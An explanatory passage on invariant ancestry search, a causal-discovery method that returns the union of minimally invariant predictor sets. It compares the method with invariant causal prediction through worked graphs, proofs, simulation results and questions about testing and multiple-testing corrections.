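# Invariant ancestry search: finding causal ancestors when invariant causal prediction returns nothing

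## Invariant causal prediction and why it can return an empty set

Invariant ancestry search (IAS) is a statistical method for finding causes of one variable, the response, among a set of measured predictors. Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022) introduced it in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It uses data from several environments, which are conditions that differ in how some of the variables arise. In a study of yeast, for instance, the response might be the activity of one gene and the predictors the activity of all the others. Ordinary cells could be one environment and cells that lack some gene another.

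IAS builds on an older method for the same kind of data, invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen set out in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015). ICP looks only for direct causes and keeps the risk of returning a false one below a chosen limit, but as a result it often returns none. IAS addresses this by also accepting indirect causes. Its output is the union of all "minimally invariant" sets of predictors, which contains everything that ICP would find with error-free tests, and often more.

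### Causal graphs and tests

Both methods start from a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. The model can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. This graph must be acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. It has a node for the response Y, nodes for the predictors X1 to Xd, and a node E for the environment. No arrow points into E. An arrow from E to X1 means that X1 is generated differently in different environments, for example because an experimenter has set X1's value in one of them.

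The parents of Y are its direct causes. Its ancestors are all variables with a directed path to Y, including its parents. Its children are the variables it directly causes, and its descendants are all variables that can be reached from Y by a directed path.

A graph also shows which variables carry information about each other. Information can travel along any path of arrows, whichever way they point, unless something on the path blocks it. What matters is how the arrows meet at each intermediate variable B:

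- Chain, A → B → C: the path is open, and conditioning on B (holding its value fixed) blocks it.
- Fork, A ← B → C: the path is open, and conditioning on B blocks it.
- Collider, A → B ← C: the path is blocked, and conditioning on B or on a descendant of B opens it.

Colliders differ from the other cases because conditioning on one can open a path. For example, rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated, but once we know that the lawn is wet, learning that it did not rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on. A path is blocked if it is blocked at any point. A set S d-separates two variables if conditioning on S blocks every path between them.

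In a structural causal model, d-separation implies independence in the data. Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data reflects a d-separation in the graph. It fails when effects cancel exactly. In an example from Peters and colleagues, Y = X2 + X3 + noise while X3 = −X2 + noise, so the direct effect of X2 on Y and its effect through X3 add up to zero. The IAS paper assumes faithfulness and that the data include every relevant variable.

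A test has level α if it rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, and its power is the probability that it rejects a false one. Mogensen and colleagues mostly use the large-sample versions: as the sample size grows, the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis ends up no higher than α, and the probability of rejecting a false one tends to 1. A test "accepts" a hypothesis when it fails to reject it, which may only mean that there were too few data.

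### Invariant sets and the guarantee of ICP

A set S of predictors is invariant if Y is independent of E given X_S, the variables in S. This means that once those variables are known, knowing which environment an observation came from gives no further information about Y. In one of the yeast examples in Peters and colleagues, the response is the activity of gene YMR321C, which varies more in the deletion strains than in ordinary cells, so the empty set is not invariant. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference between the environments is no longer significant, so the set containing only that gene passes the test.

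The parents of Y always form an invariant set if no environment acts on Y directly. Given its parents, Y varies only through its own noise, which has the same distribution in every environment. The same result follows from the graph, because conditioning on the parents blocks every path from E to Y. A path that enters Y through a parent is blocked there, since the parent is the middle of a chain or a fork. A path that enters Y through a child must contain a collider among the descendants of Y, because E has only outgoing arrows. Neither that collider nor any of its descendants can be a parent of Y without creating a cycle, so the path stays blocked. If E has an arrow into Y, no conditioning set can block it, and under faithfulness no set is invariant.

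Other sets may be invariant too, and the data do not reveal which of them is the parent set. ICP therefore tests every subset of the predictors for invariance and returns the intersection of those it accepts. With an oracle that makes no testing errors, the output is

S_ICP = the intersection of all invariant sets,

which lies inside the parent set because the parent set is one of the sets in the intersection.

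With real data, a test of level α accepts the parent set with probability at least 1 − α, because that set is invariant. Whenever the test accepts it, the intersection contains only parents. So, with probability at least 1 − α, the output contains only parents.

The guarantee does not depend on what the test does with any other set, so ICP needs no correction for the 2^d tests it runs, and the test needs no power. A test that accepted every set would accept the empty set, so the intersection would be empty and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee does not require faithfulness either. It does require the test to have the correct level, which is not always easy to ensure. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, found that two natural designs for a nonparametric invariance test rejected true hypotheses at rates of 0.493 and 1.000, when the nominal rate was 0.05.

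### Two graphs on which ICP falls short

Mogensen and colleagues show the weakness of ICP on two small graphs. In graph A the environment acts on X1 and X2, both of these act on X3, X3 acts on Y, and Y acts on X4:

E → X1, E → X2, X1 → X3, X2 → X3, X3 → Y, Y → X4.

Graph B has the same arrows plus X1 → Y. The table lists the subsets of X1, X2 and X3, with an open path for each one that is not invariant. Adding X4 to a set changes none of the entries.

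| Set | Graph A | Graph B |
|---|---|---|
| empty | open: E → X1 → X3 → Y | open: E → X1 → Y |
| {1} | open: E → X2 → X3 → Y | open: E → X2 → X3 → Y |
| {2} | open: E → X1 → X3 → Y | open: E → X1 → Y |
| {3} | invariant | open: E → X1 → Y |
| {1,2} | invariant | invariant |
| {1,3} | invariant | invariant |
| {2,3} | invariant | open: E → X1 → Y |
| {1,2,3} | invariant | invariant |

In graph A, the only parent of Y is X3, and the environment influences Y only through X3. Conditioning on X3 blocks that influence, but so does conditioning on X1 and X2 together, which are further upstream. The sets {3} and {1,2} have no member in common, so ICP returns the empty set.

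In graph B the parents are X1 and X3. Only X1 can block the new path E → X1 → Y, so every invariant set contains it. E's remaining influence, through X2, can be blocked at either X2 or X3, so some invariant sets omit X3. ICP therefore returns {1}, which is correct but misses the parent X3. The output is not an invariant set in either graph.

### Which parents ICP can find

When E is not a parent of Y, Mogensen and colleagues prove that the oracle output has a closed form:

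S_ICP = PA_Y ∩ (CH_E ∪ PA(AN_Y ∩ CH_E)).

PA_Y and AN_Y are the parents and ancestors of Y, CH_E are the children of E, and PA(·) gives the parents of a set's members. In words, ICP finds a parent of Y only if the environment acts directly on that parent or on one of its children that is also an ancestor of Y.

If E acts directly on a parent X of Y, only X can block the path E → X → Y. Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, had already proved that a parent under direct intervention belongs to every set that d-separates Y from the interventions, and had noted that ICP can sometimes find a parent without a direct intervention on it. The other half of the formula accounts for those parents, which ICP finds because of a collider. For example, if E and X2 both act on X1, and X1 and X2 both act on Y, an invariant set has to contain X1 to block E → X1 → Y. But X1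 is a collider on the path E → X1 ← X2 → Y, so conditioning on X1 opens that path, and only X2 can block it. ICP therefore returns both parents, although E acts directly on only X1.

To prove the converse, one takes a parent that meets neither condition and constructs an invariant set without it. The set consists of the other parents of Y, the omitted variable's parents, its children that are ancestors of Y, and the other parents of those children. For X3, this construction gives {1,2} in both graph A and graph B, which is the set that keeps X3 out of the intersection.

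The formula agrees with the table. In both graphs, CH_E is {1,2}, and neither X1 nor X2 has a parent other than E, so the bracket contains no other predictors. In graph A, the parent set {3} has no element in common with {1,2}, so the output is empty. In graph B, the parent set {1,3} has only X1 in common with {1,2}, so the output is {1}.

It also covers the favourable cases that Peters and colleagues identified for linear Gaussian models. ICP recovers all parents if every predictor receives its own intervention. A single intervention can be enough if it targets the "youngest" parent, which has arrows from all the other parents, as X1 does in the collider example above.

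### Two causes of an empty result

ICP would return the empty set for graph A even with infinite data from the same environments, because {3} and {1,2} would both remain invariant. Patel calls the missing condition "parent activation", which requires every set lacking some parent of Y to show a difference between environments. The set {1,2} violates it. In the extreme cases, where the data come from a single environment or the environments act on no ancestor of Y, the empty set is itself invariant, so ICP must return the empty set.

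The solution is to run a different experiment. If some environment also acted on X3, the formula would give {3}. Gamella and Heinze-Deml developed a procedure that runs ICP after each experiment and uses the accepted sets to choose which variable to intervene on next. This isn't possible when the experimenter cannot choose the interventions, as with most existing data.

ICP can also return an empty set because the test has low power, even when the environments are informative enough. Li and Goeman (2026), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, reformulate ICP as selecting a variable exactly when the test rejects every set that leaves the variable out. With ten predictors, there are 512 such sets for each variable, and falsely accepting any one of them removes the variable from the output. If the test accepts the empty set, ICP selects no variables. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb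 (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, list limited power at moderate sample sizes among the main drawbacks of ICP.

More data usually help when a test is weak, but not always. A fast version of ICP fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals, the prediction errors, between environments. Suppose Y = 2X + noise in one environment and Y = −X + noise in the other, with the same number of observations in each and the same distribution of X, symmetric around zero. The pooled line has slope 0.5, and the residuals are 1.5X + noise and −1.5X + noise, which have the same distribution. The test will accept {X} at any sample size even though the slope has changed sign. Zhang and colleagues point out this weakness and attribute part of their own method's higher power to also requiring the regression coefficients to stay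 constant. A better test could prevent this kind of empty result, but no test can help in graph A.

In practice it can be hard to tell which of these reasons explains an empty set. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, looked for the causes of national fertility rates among nine predictors, with continents as environments. At level 0.1 their test accepted three sets. One contained only the mortality rate of children under five. The other two contained infant mortality and various economic and social indicators, but not under-five mortality, so the intersection was empty. The two mortality rates are so highly correlated that either can often replace the other, and the analysis does not show whether more data would separate them.

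Heinze-Deml and colleagues proposed recovering some information in such cases with "defining sets", the smallest sets that share at least one member with every accepted set. Infant and under-five mortality form one, so with probability at least 1 − α at least one of the two is a direct cause of fertility. Li and Goeman extend the idea to a lower bound on the number of parents in any chosen set. Both proposals still target direct causes, which limits what they can do for graph A. Its defining sets are {1,3} and {2,3}, so a user learns that each contains a parent but not that the parent is X3. IAS does not try to distinguish parents from other ancestors, and on the same graph it returns X1, X2 and X3.

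## Minimally invariant sets and why they contain only ancestors

ICP returns nothing on graph A because two of the invariant sets, {3} and {1,2}, have no member in common. IAS combines such sets instead of intersecting them. Mogensen and colleagues call a set minimally invariant if it is invariant and none of its proper subsets is. The oracle output of IAS is

S_IAS = the union of all minimally invariant sets.

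In graph A, the minimally invariant sets are {3} and {1,2}. Every other invariant set, such as {1,3} or {3,4}, contains one of these two. In graph B, the minimally invariant sets are {1,2} and {1,3}. The union is {1,2,3} in both cases, so IAS finds the parent X3, which ICP misses on both graphs. In graph A, {1,2} is minimally invariant even though it has more members than {3}, because {1}, {2} and the empty set are not invariant.

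The difference between the methods is largest on a chain:

E → X1 → X2 → X3 → Y.

Conditioning on any one predictor blocks the only path from E to Y, so {1}, {2} and {3} are all minimally invariant. Their intersection is empty and their union is {1,2,3}. In a chain of a hundred predictors, ICP would likewise return none of them and IAS would return all hundred.

The output does not distinguish X3, the only parent in the chain, from X1 and X2. Thams (2022) describes this as one of the method's drawbacks in *Causality and Distribution Shift*, a doctoral thesis that includes the IAS paper. The output can also be incomplete. Suppose that E acts on X1, and X1 acts on Y both directly and through X2. Only X1 can block the path E → X1 → Y, and conditioning on X1 also blocks the path through X2. The only minimally invariant set is therefore {1}, so both IAS and invariant causal prediction miss the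 parent X2. A predictor appears in the output of IAS only if it belongs to an invariant set that contains no smaller invariant set.

### Checking a set one element at a time

By definition, checking whether an invariant set of ten predictors is minimally invariant requires checking all 1,023 of its proper subsets. Proposition 3.2 of the IAS paper reduces this to ten checks, because an invariant set is minimally invariant if and only if it stops being invariant whenever any single element is removed. For a known graph, *Finding Minimal d-separators in Linear Time and Applications* (van der Zander and Liśkiewicz, 2020) gives an even faster check.

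It is not obvious that this shortcut works, because removing variables can destroy invariance and then restore it. In the graph E → X1 ← X2 → Y, the set {1,2} is invariant. Removing X2 leaves {1}, which is not invariant because X1 is a collider. Removing X1 as well leaves the empty set, which is invariant. The shortcut would fail if removing any one variable from some set destroyed invariance but removing two restored it. It works in this graph because removing X1 alone leaves {2}, which is invariant.

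The proof shows that if an invariant set has a smaller invariant subset, we can always remove some single variable from the larger set and keep it invariant. Suppose instead that S is invariant and has a smaller invariant subset, but that removing any single variable from S destroys invariance. We remove the variables that are not in the subset one at a time, starting with the earliest in the causal order, until the remaining set T is invariant. Let k be the last variable removed. Putting k back destroys invariance, so conditioning on k must open a path between E and Y on which k is a collider or a descendant of one. Given T, there are therefore open paths from both E and Y that end with an arrow into k.

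Removing k from the full set S also destroys invariance, so k must block some other path between E and Y. It can only do so as a non-collider, which means that it has an outgoing arrow on that path. Say the arrow points towards Y (the other case is similar). There are two possibilities for the stretch from k to Y:

- It has no collider. Then it is also open given T, and joining it to the open path from E into k gives an open path from E to Y. This contradicts the invariance of T.
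- It has a collider. The first one is a descendant of k, and it is open only if S contains it or one of its descendants. The other removed variables come before k in the causal order, so this member of S must be in T. But then T already contains a descendant of k, which would open the original collider path without k. This again contradicts the invariance of T.

### Why only ancestors appear

S_IAS contains only ancestors of Y (Proposition 3.3). This is because if S is invariant, so is S*, the set of members of S that are ancestors of Y. An invariant set that contains a non-ancestor therefore has an invariant proper subset and cannot be minimal. In graph A, for example, {3,4} contains X4, an effect of Y, and dropping X4 leaves the invariant set {3}.

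To prove that S* is invariant, Mogensen and colleagues suppose that some path between E and Y is open given S* and derive a contradiction:

1. S is invariant, so it blocks the path. The only variables in S that are not in S* are non-ancestors of Y, and adding a variable can block an open path only at a non-collider. The path must therefore pass through some non-ancestor Z.
2. Every collider on the path is an ancestor of Y. The path is open given S*, so each collider is in S* or has a descendant in S*, and S* contains only ancestors of Y.
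3. Every non-collider between E and Y on the path has an outgoing arrow along it. Following the arrows in that direction leads either to a collider or to the end of the path. The end must be Y, since no arrow points into E. In both cases the variable is an ancestor of Y.
4. Z is therefore an ancestor of Y, which contradicts step 1.

The result is older than IAS. Under faithfulness, a set is invariant exactly when it d-separates E from Y, so the minimally invariant sets are the minimal d-separators of E and Y. Tian, Paz and Pearl studied such sets in a 1998 technical report, and Mogensen and colleagues credit them with general versions of Propositions 3.2 and 3.3. *An Algorithm for Finding Minimum D-Separating Sets in Belief Networks*, by Acid and de Campos, addresses the related problem of finding a smallest separator, which in graph A is {3}. IAS needs all the minimal separators, including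 {1,2}. IAS was new in using the environment as one of the two separated variables, so that a result about known graphs could be used to find causes when the graph is unknown.

Claassen and Heskes proved another general version in 2011, which *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) restates. If two variables are dependent given a set W but independent given W and Z, then Z is an ancestor of one of the two variables or of a member of W. In IAS, this means that each member of a minimally invariant set is an ancestor of E, of Y or of another member. E has no ancestors, and the last member in the causal order is not an ancestor of any other member, so it must be an ancestor of Y. The member before it is an ancestor of Y or of the last member, and is therefore an ancestor of Y in either case. Repeating this step for each earlier member shows that the whole set consists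 of ancestors of Y.

### The union is invariant and contains the output of ICP

When E is not a parent of Y, S_IAS is invariant and contains S_ICP (Proposition 3.4). The two sets are equal exactly when S_ICP is invariant.

Unions of invariant sets are not always invariant. In the graph

E → X1 ← X2 → X3 ← X4 → Y,

the sets {1} and {3} are both invariant, because each leaves one of the two colliders closed. Their union {1,3} opens both colliders and connects E to Y. Neither set is minimally invariant, however, since the empty set is invariant here too.

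This cannot happen for minimally invariant sets. Suppose that a path from E to Y is open given S_IAS. Any minimally invariant set S blocks this path. S cannot block it at a non-collider, because S_IAS contains S and would then block it too. So the path must have a collider that S leaves closed.

Let c be the first collider on the path from E. Since the path is open given S_IAS, c or one of its descendants is in S_IAS, so c is an ancestor of Y by Proposition 3.3 and has a directed path to Y. The stretch from E to c is open given S, so S must contain c or some variable on that directed path, because otherwise E would be connected to Y given S. Either way, c is open given S. The same argument applies to each later collider in turn, so every collider on the path is open given S. Then S does not block the path, which is a contradiction.

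S_ICP is the intersection of all invariant sets, so it is contained in every minimally invariant set and therefore in their union, S_IAS. If S_ICP is invariant, it is the only minimally invariant set, because every other invariant set contains it, and so it equals S_IAS. If S_ICP is not invariant, it must be a strict subset of S_IAS, because S_IAS is invariant. This is the case on graphs A and B, so IAS returns more variables than ICP there.

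### When IAS returns nothing

Mogensen and colleagues describe S_IAS as "non-empty" in the introduction to their paper and on their conference slides. The claim needs two qualifications.

If the environment has no effect on Y, the empty set is invariant. It is then the only minimally invariant set, because it is a subset of every other set, so the union of all minimally invariant sets is empty. This would happen in graph A if the environment acted only on X4, which is an effect of Y.

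If the environment acts on Y directly, no set is invariant, so there are no minimally invariant sets. The output is then the empty set, because the paper defines the union of no sets that way. Proposition 3.4 excludes this case because the output is not invariant.

In all other cases the claim is correct, as long as the data include every relevant variable. If E affects Y only indirectly, the parent set is invariant, so it contains at least one minimally invariant set. That set cannot be empty, because a directed path from E to Y is open when we condition on nothing. So S_IAS contains at least one variable exactly when E is an ancestor of Y but not a parent.

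An empty oracle output is therefore more informative from IAS than from ICP. ICP may return the empty set just because the environment's influence can be blocked in several places, as in graph A. IAS returns it only if the environment has no effect on Y, in which case the empty set is invariant, or if the environment acts on Y directly, in which case no set is invariant. An oracle can tell these two cases apart by checking whether the empty set is invariant.

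### Hidden variables and environments with causes

The results so far assume that nothing causes E and that the data include all relevant variables. Mogensen and colleagues show that much of the theory still holds without these assumptions.

When some variables are hidden, IAS searches only among the observed predictors, and its output still contains only ancestors of Y. Every subset of a set of observed variables also contains only observed variables, so a set that is minimally invariant among the observed predictors is also minimally invariant in the full system. Hidden variables can thus remove variables from the oracle output but cannot add non-ancestors. For example, if X2 were hidden in graph A, {1,2} would no longer be available and IAS would return only X3. ICP would now return X3 too, because every remaining invariant set contains it. *Ancestral Causal Inference* (2016) proves the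 rule of Claassen and Heskes with hidden variables allowed, which leads to the same conclusion about ancestors.

Proposition 3.4 holds if at least one set of observed variables is invariant, but it can fail when hidden variables leave no such set. Suppose that E → X1 → Y and that a hidden variable H causes both X1 and Y. Neither the empty set nor {X1} is invariant, because the empty set leaves the directed path open and conditioning on X1 opens E → X1 ← H → Y. IAS then returns nothing, even though X1 is a parent of Y and the environment acts on X1.

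Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, study how hidden variables affect the search for parents. If X affects Y only through a hidden variable, X becomes a parent of Y in the graph of the observed variables, although it is only an ancestor in the full graph. Whether a cause counts as direct therefore depends partly on what was measured, which makes IAS's failure to separate parents from other ancestors somewhat less of a drawback. Borriero et al. prove that, without hidden confounding, Y's distribution given its parents in the observed graph is still invariant. This result fails when X and Y have a hidden common cause. For that case they use a weaker form of invariance, which allows the noise in Y to be correlated with Y's parents, and they require instrumental variables to identify the effects.

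Proposition 3.3 still holds when the environment E has causes, provided that E is an ancestor of Y. A path can then leave E through an incoming arrow, but the variables it reaches by following arrows backwards are ancestors of E and hence of Y, so the same proof works. Of the paper's results, only the closed formula for S_ICP depends on E having no causes.

If E is not an ancestor of Y, a minimally invariant set can contain variables that are not ancestors of Y. Suppose that Y is a disease, X1 is a symptom of it, and doctors choose a patient's hospital, E, according to the symptom. The graph is Y → X1 → E. The only invariant set is {1}, so both IAS and ICP would return the symptom as a cause of the disease.

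### How often IAS finds more than ICP

The theory guarantees that the oracle output of IAS is at least as large as that of ICP when all relevant variables are observed and E does not act on Y directly. To see how often it is strictly larger, Mogensen and colleagues computed both outputs on random graphs with 4 to 20 predictors. They chose Y at random among the variables with at least one parent, let E act on a given number of predictors but not on Y, and kept only graphs in which E affected Y. Sparse graphs had on average as many arrows among the predictors and Y as there were variables (21 with 20 predictors), and dense graphs had three quarters of all possible arrows (about 158 with 20 predictors). Each point in their results is based on 50,000 graphs.

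IAS returned strictly more than ICP on many of the graphs. The share of such graphs grew with the number of predictors and shrank as the environment acted on more of them, probably because larger graphs with few interventions have more places where the environment's influence can be blocked. When the environment acts on every predictor, the share is zero because ICP recovers all the parents of Y, so its output is invariant and equals that of IAS.

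These figures depend on how the graphs were sampled, and the sampling excluded both cases in which IAS must return nothing. They also show only how often IAS finds more variables, not how many of the additional variables are parents.

Patel gives more general conditions under which the two methods agree. Parent activation rules out invariant sets that lack a parent of Y, and "descendant activation" requires every set that contains a descendant of Y to show a difference between environments. Patel proves that if both hold, and no environment changes how Y arises from its parents, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all parents and no descendants of Y. The parent set is then the only minimally invariant set, so ICP and IAS both return it.

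Parent activation is enough for this last conclusion, because it ensures that every invariant set contains the parent set, which is itself invariant. Without descendant activation, there may be additional invariant sets, such as {3,4} in graph A, but they all contain the parent set and so are not minimal.

Patel suggests that parent activation holds if, for each parent, some environment shifts that parent's distribution given the other parents and the effects of the shift do not cancel. This condition seems too weak unless the requirement about cancellation is read very broadly. In the chain, the environment shifts the distribution of the only parent, X3, but {1} is still invariant. Under the assumptions of the IAS paper, the exact condition is that the closed formula for S_ICP returns every parent of Y.

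Patel ran small simulations with eight predictors, three of them parents, to check whether the parent set was accepted while every smaller set was rejected. With the conditions built in, this happened in three of eight random models at a sample size of 500 and in seven of eight at 2,000. In another simulation, Patel weakened parent activation and then removed it. The intersection of the accepted sets shrank towards the empty set, and its overlap with the parent set, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.41 to 0.15 and then to 0.03.

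Patel did not test the union of minimally invariant sets, so the experiment does not show how much IAS would have recovered. IAS returns more than ICP only when there are at least two minimally invariant sets, so a failure of parent activation does not by itself give IAS an advantage. In the earlier example where X1 acts on Y both directly and through X2, parent activation fails because {1} is invariant without X2, but ICP and IAS both return {1}.

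## Finding the sets from data and what the search costs

With real data there is no oracle, so IAS relies on a statistical test to decide which sets are invariant. Mogensen and colleagues give a search procedure, Algorithm 1, that works with any such test:

1. Test the empty set at level α0. If the test accepts it, stop and return the empty set.
2. Go through the other sets in order of size, starting with single predictors.
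3. Skip any set that contains an already accepted set. Test every other set, and keep it if the test accepts it.
4. Stop when no sets are left or when the accepted sets cover all predictors. Return the union of the accepted sets.

The search tests smaller sets first and skips any set that contains an accepted one, so no accepted set contains another. On graph A, an error-free test rejects the empty set, {1}, {2} and {4}, and accepts {3}. Among the pairs, the search skips the three that contain X3, rejects {1,4} and {2,4}, and accepts {1,2}. Every larger set contains {3} or {1,2}, so the search ends after eight tests instead of 16.

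For linear models, Mogensen and colleagues use the residual test from the fast version of ICP. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a t-test compares the means of the pooled regression's residuals between environments, an F-test compares their variances, and a Bonferroni correction accounts for running two tests. IAS can also use any other valid test of whether Y is independent of E given X_S.

### What the test has to get right

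In Theorem 5.2 of the IAS paper, each test is run at level α/C, where C is a correction factor such as 2^d. The theorem assumes that the test has the correct level for every minimally invariant set, and power against every non-invariant set that does not contain a minimally invariant one. Under these assumptions, the probability that the output equals S_IAS is at least 1 − α in the large-sample limit. Since S_IAS contains only ancestors of Y, the same bound holds for the probability that the output contains only ancestors.

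The proof bounds the probability of two kinds of error. The search may reject a minimally invariant set, which happens with probability at most α/C for each such set in the limit. There are at most C of these sets, so the probability of rejecting any of them is at most α in the limit. The search may also accept a non-invariant set that contains no minimally invariant set, but the probability of this tends to zero because the test has power. All other sets contain a minimally invariant set, so the search skips them if it has made no mistake so far.

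Either error can put a non-ancestor in the output. In graph A, if the test wrongly rejects {3}, the search goes on to test {3,4}. That set is invariant, so the test will probably accept it, which adds X4, an effect of Y, to the output. Wrongly accepting {4} also adds X4.

The second error cannot invalidate ICP's guarantee, because accepting additional sets can only make its intersection smaller. IAS takes a union, so it needs a test with power. The ICP guarantee also holds at any sample size for which the test has level α, whereas Theorem 5.2 covers only the limit of large samples. Mogensen and colleagues leave finite-sample guarantees to future work.

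Theorem 5.1 covers the simpler task of testing whether one given set S is minimally invariant. The rule rejects this hypothesis if the test rejects S, or if it accepts at least one set formed by removing a single element from S. If the test has asymptotic level and power, the rule has asymptotic level α and power of at least 1 − α. The power may stay below 1 because, when S is invariant but not minimal, the rule relies on the test accepting a smaller invariant set, which a level-α test fails to do with probability up to α. A rejection means only that S is not minimally invariant, and S may still consist entirely of ancestors.

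### Weak environments and the empty-set threshold

False acceptances are most likely when the environment has a weak effect on Y. Suppose that in graph A the mean of Y differs slightly between two environments, and that X4 = Y + noise, where Y and the noise have equal variance. Regressing Y on X4 removes part of this difference. Measured in standard deviations, the difference left in the residuals is on average about 71% of the original difference in Y.

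If the test statistic for the empty set is 2.2 standard errors (p ≈ 0.03), the statistic for {4} will typically be about 1.6 (p ≈ 0.12). With both tests at level 0.05, the search rejects the empty set, accepts {4} and returns X4 as an ancestor, whereas ICP would at worst return nothing.

Mogensen and colleagues guard against this by testing the empty set at a stricter level α0, for instance 10^−6 when α is 0.05. The search then continues only if the environment has a very clear effect. In the example, a statistic that just passes this threshold is about 4.9 standard errors. The corresponding statistic for {4} would be about 3.5 (p ≈ 0.0005), so the test would usually reject {4} as well. The asymptotic guarantee still holds, because a test with power eventually rejects a false hypothesis at any fixed level. However, IAS returns the empty set more often in small samples.

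Patel's simulations show how much harm false acceptances can do. They began with 1,000 predictors, four of them parents, and a screening step reduced these to ten. Patel then compared the intersection of all accepted sets with a "minimal rule" that returns one accepted set of the smallest size. At a sample size of 500, the test accepted on average 0.8 of the ten single-predictor sets, so the minimal rule often returned a wrong one, while the intersection was empty. At 2,000, the test accepted no single predictors, but the minimal rule still returned 0.62 non-parents per run, while the intersection returned none. IAS differs from the minimal rule, and a non-parent may still be an ancestor, but IAS would also have included every wrongly accepted single predictor in its union.

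The intersection also contained non-parents, an average of 0.38 per run at a sample size of 1,000. Patel attributes them to runs in which the test rejected the parent set.

A strict α0 does not help if the test cannot detect a violation. Zhang and colleagues give an example for the residual test. Let Y = X1 + noise and X2 = X1 + U, where X1 has variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, and U has variance 4 in the first and 1 in the second. X2 is an effect of X1 and not an ancestor of Y. The set {2} is not invariant, because the slope of Y on X2 is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second.

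With equal sample sizes, the pooled slope is 0.5 and the residuals have the same distribution in both environments. The residual test therefore accepts {2} at its nominal rate at any sample size. It also accepts {1}, and with enough data it rejects the empty set at any α0. Zhang and colleagues point out that ICP returns nothing here. IAS would do worse by returning both X1 and X2. This doesn't contradict Theorem 5.2, because the residual test doesn't satisfy the theorem's power assumption.

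### Is there a suitable test?

No test meets the requirements for all distributions. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that when the conditioning variables are continuous, a conditional independence test that keeps its level in general cannot also have useful power. Users of IAS therefore have to restrict the distributions they consider, for example to linear Gaussian models.

Keeping the level can also be hard in practice. Patel compared several nonparametric tests by applying each to the true parent set, so every rejection was an error. The data had ten predictors, five environments and 2,000 observations, and the nominal error rate was 0.05. The table gives the error rates for data generated by a linear mechanism, a nonlinear but unbounded one, and one that levels off at extreme values.

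| Test | Linear | Unbounded | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare observations with similar predicted Y | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.240 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 |
| Patel's chosen test | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.087 |

The first test fails because it reduces all the predictors to one number, the predicted value of Y, and so does not fully condition on them. The second test, from the same paper by Shah and Peters, has to estimate the probability of each environment given the predictors. It breaks down when strong interventions make the environment almost certain once the predictors are known. This is a problem because strong interventions also make the environments informative.

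Patel's chosen test fits a flexible regression, groups observations with similar predictor values, and shuffles the environment labels within each group. Its error rates are much closer to 0.05, but it rejected only 28% of the sets that added an effect of Y to the parents. This matters little as long as the search accepts the parent set first and skips its supersets. But if the test wrongly rejects the parent set, it may well accept one of these larger sets, as with {3,4} in graph A.

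### Correcting for many tests

The factor C must be at least as large as the number of minimally invariant sets. Setting C = 2^d is safe because it counts every subset, but it is far too large. In many applications an overly strict correction only reduces power, but in IAS low power also leads to false findings, because a test at a lower level accepts more non-invariant sets.

Mogensen and colleagues conjecture that a graph with d predictors has at most 3^⌈d/3⌉ minimally invariant sets, where ⌈d/3⌉ is d/3 rounded up, and they suggest using this number as C. Two parallel chains of three predictors show where it comes from:

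E → X1 → X2 → X3 → Y and E → X4 → X5 → X6 → Y.

A set is invariant if it blocks both chains, and any one predictor in a chain blocks it. Each minimally invariant set therefore contains exactly one of X1, X2 and X3 and exactly one of X4, X5 and X6, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 sets. Three chains of two would give eight sets, and a single chain of six would give six. With d/3 chains of three, there are 3^(d/3) such sets.

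No minimally invariant set contains another, so by Sperner's theorem there are at most as many minimally invariant sets as there are subsets of size d/2 (rounded down). This bound is smaller than 2^d.

| Predictors | All subsets, 2^d | Sperner's bound | Conjectured bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 20 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 252 | 81 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 184,756 | 2,187 |

For ten predictors and α = 0.05, each test would run at a level of about 0.00005 with the first factor and 0.0006 with the last. The choice of factor made almost no difference in simulations with six predictors, but Mogensen and colleagues expect it to matter more in larger graphs. They also suggest using prior knowledge to choose the factor, by simulating many graphs with a plausible number of arrows and interventions and taking the largest number of minimally invariant sets found.

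There is some reason to doubt the conjecture. *On the Number of Minimal Separators in Graphs* (Gaspers and Mackenzie, 2015) reports a family of undirected graphs with n vertices whose number of minimal separators grows faster than 3^(n/3). Mogensen and colleagues cite this paper only for the older lower bound of 3^(n/3), and describe counting minimally invariant sets as equivalent to counting minimal separators in undirected graphs. If the two problems were fully equivalent, the conjecture would be false for large d.

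However, the known correspondence only turns directed graphs into undirected ones. To get an undirected graph with the same separators, one keeps only E, Y and their ancestors, adds an edge between any two variables with a common child, and drops the arrowheads. This step, called moralisation, adds an edge between X3 and X6, the parents of Y, in the example of the two chains. Many undirected graphs lack the required extra edges and so can't be obtained this way. The result of Gaspers and Mackenzie therefore doesn't refute the conjecture unless someone finds directed graphs with as many separators.

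Their upper bound does carry over. The number of minimal separators in any undirected graph grows no faster than n × 1.618^n, so the number of minimally invariant sets also grows much more slowly than 2^d.

### Limiting the size of the sets

The number of tests that Algorithm 1 needs depends on how early it accepts a set. At best, the test rejects the empty set and accepts every single predictor, and the search ends after d + 1 tests. With an error-free test, this happens in a chain, so a chain of a hundred predictors takes 101 tests. At worst, the test accepts nothing and the search goes through all 2^d sets. An error-free test accepts nothing whenever the environment acts on Y directly.

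For large d, Mogensen and colleagues propose testing only sets with at most m members. The number of tests is then at most

C(m) = the sum of the binomial coefficients "d choose i" for i from 0 to m.

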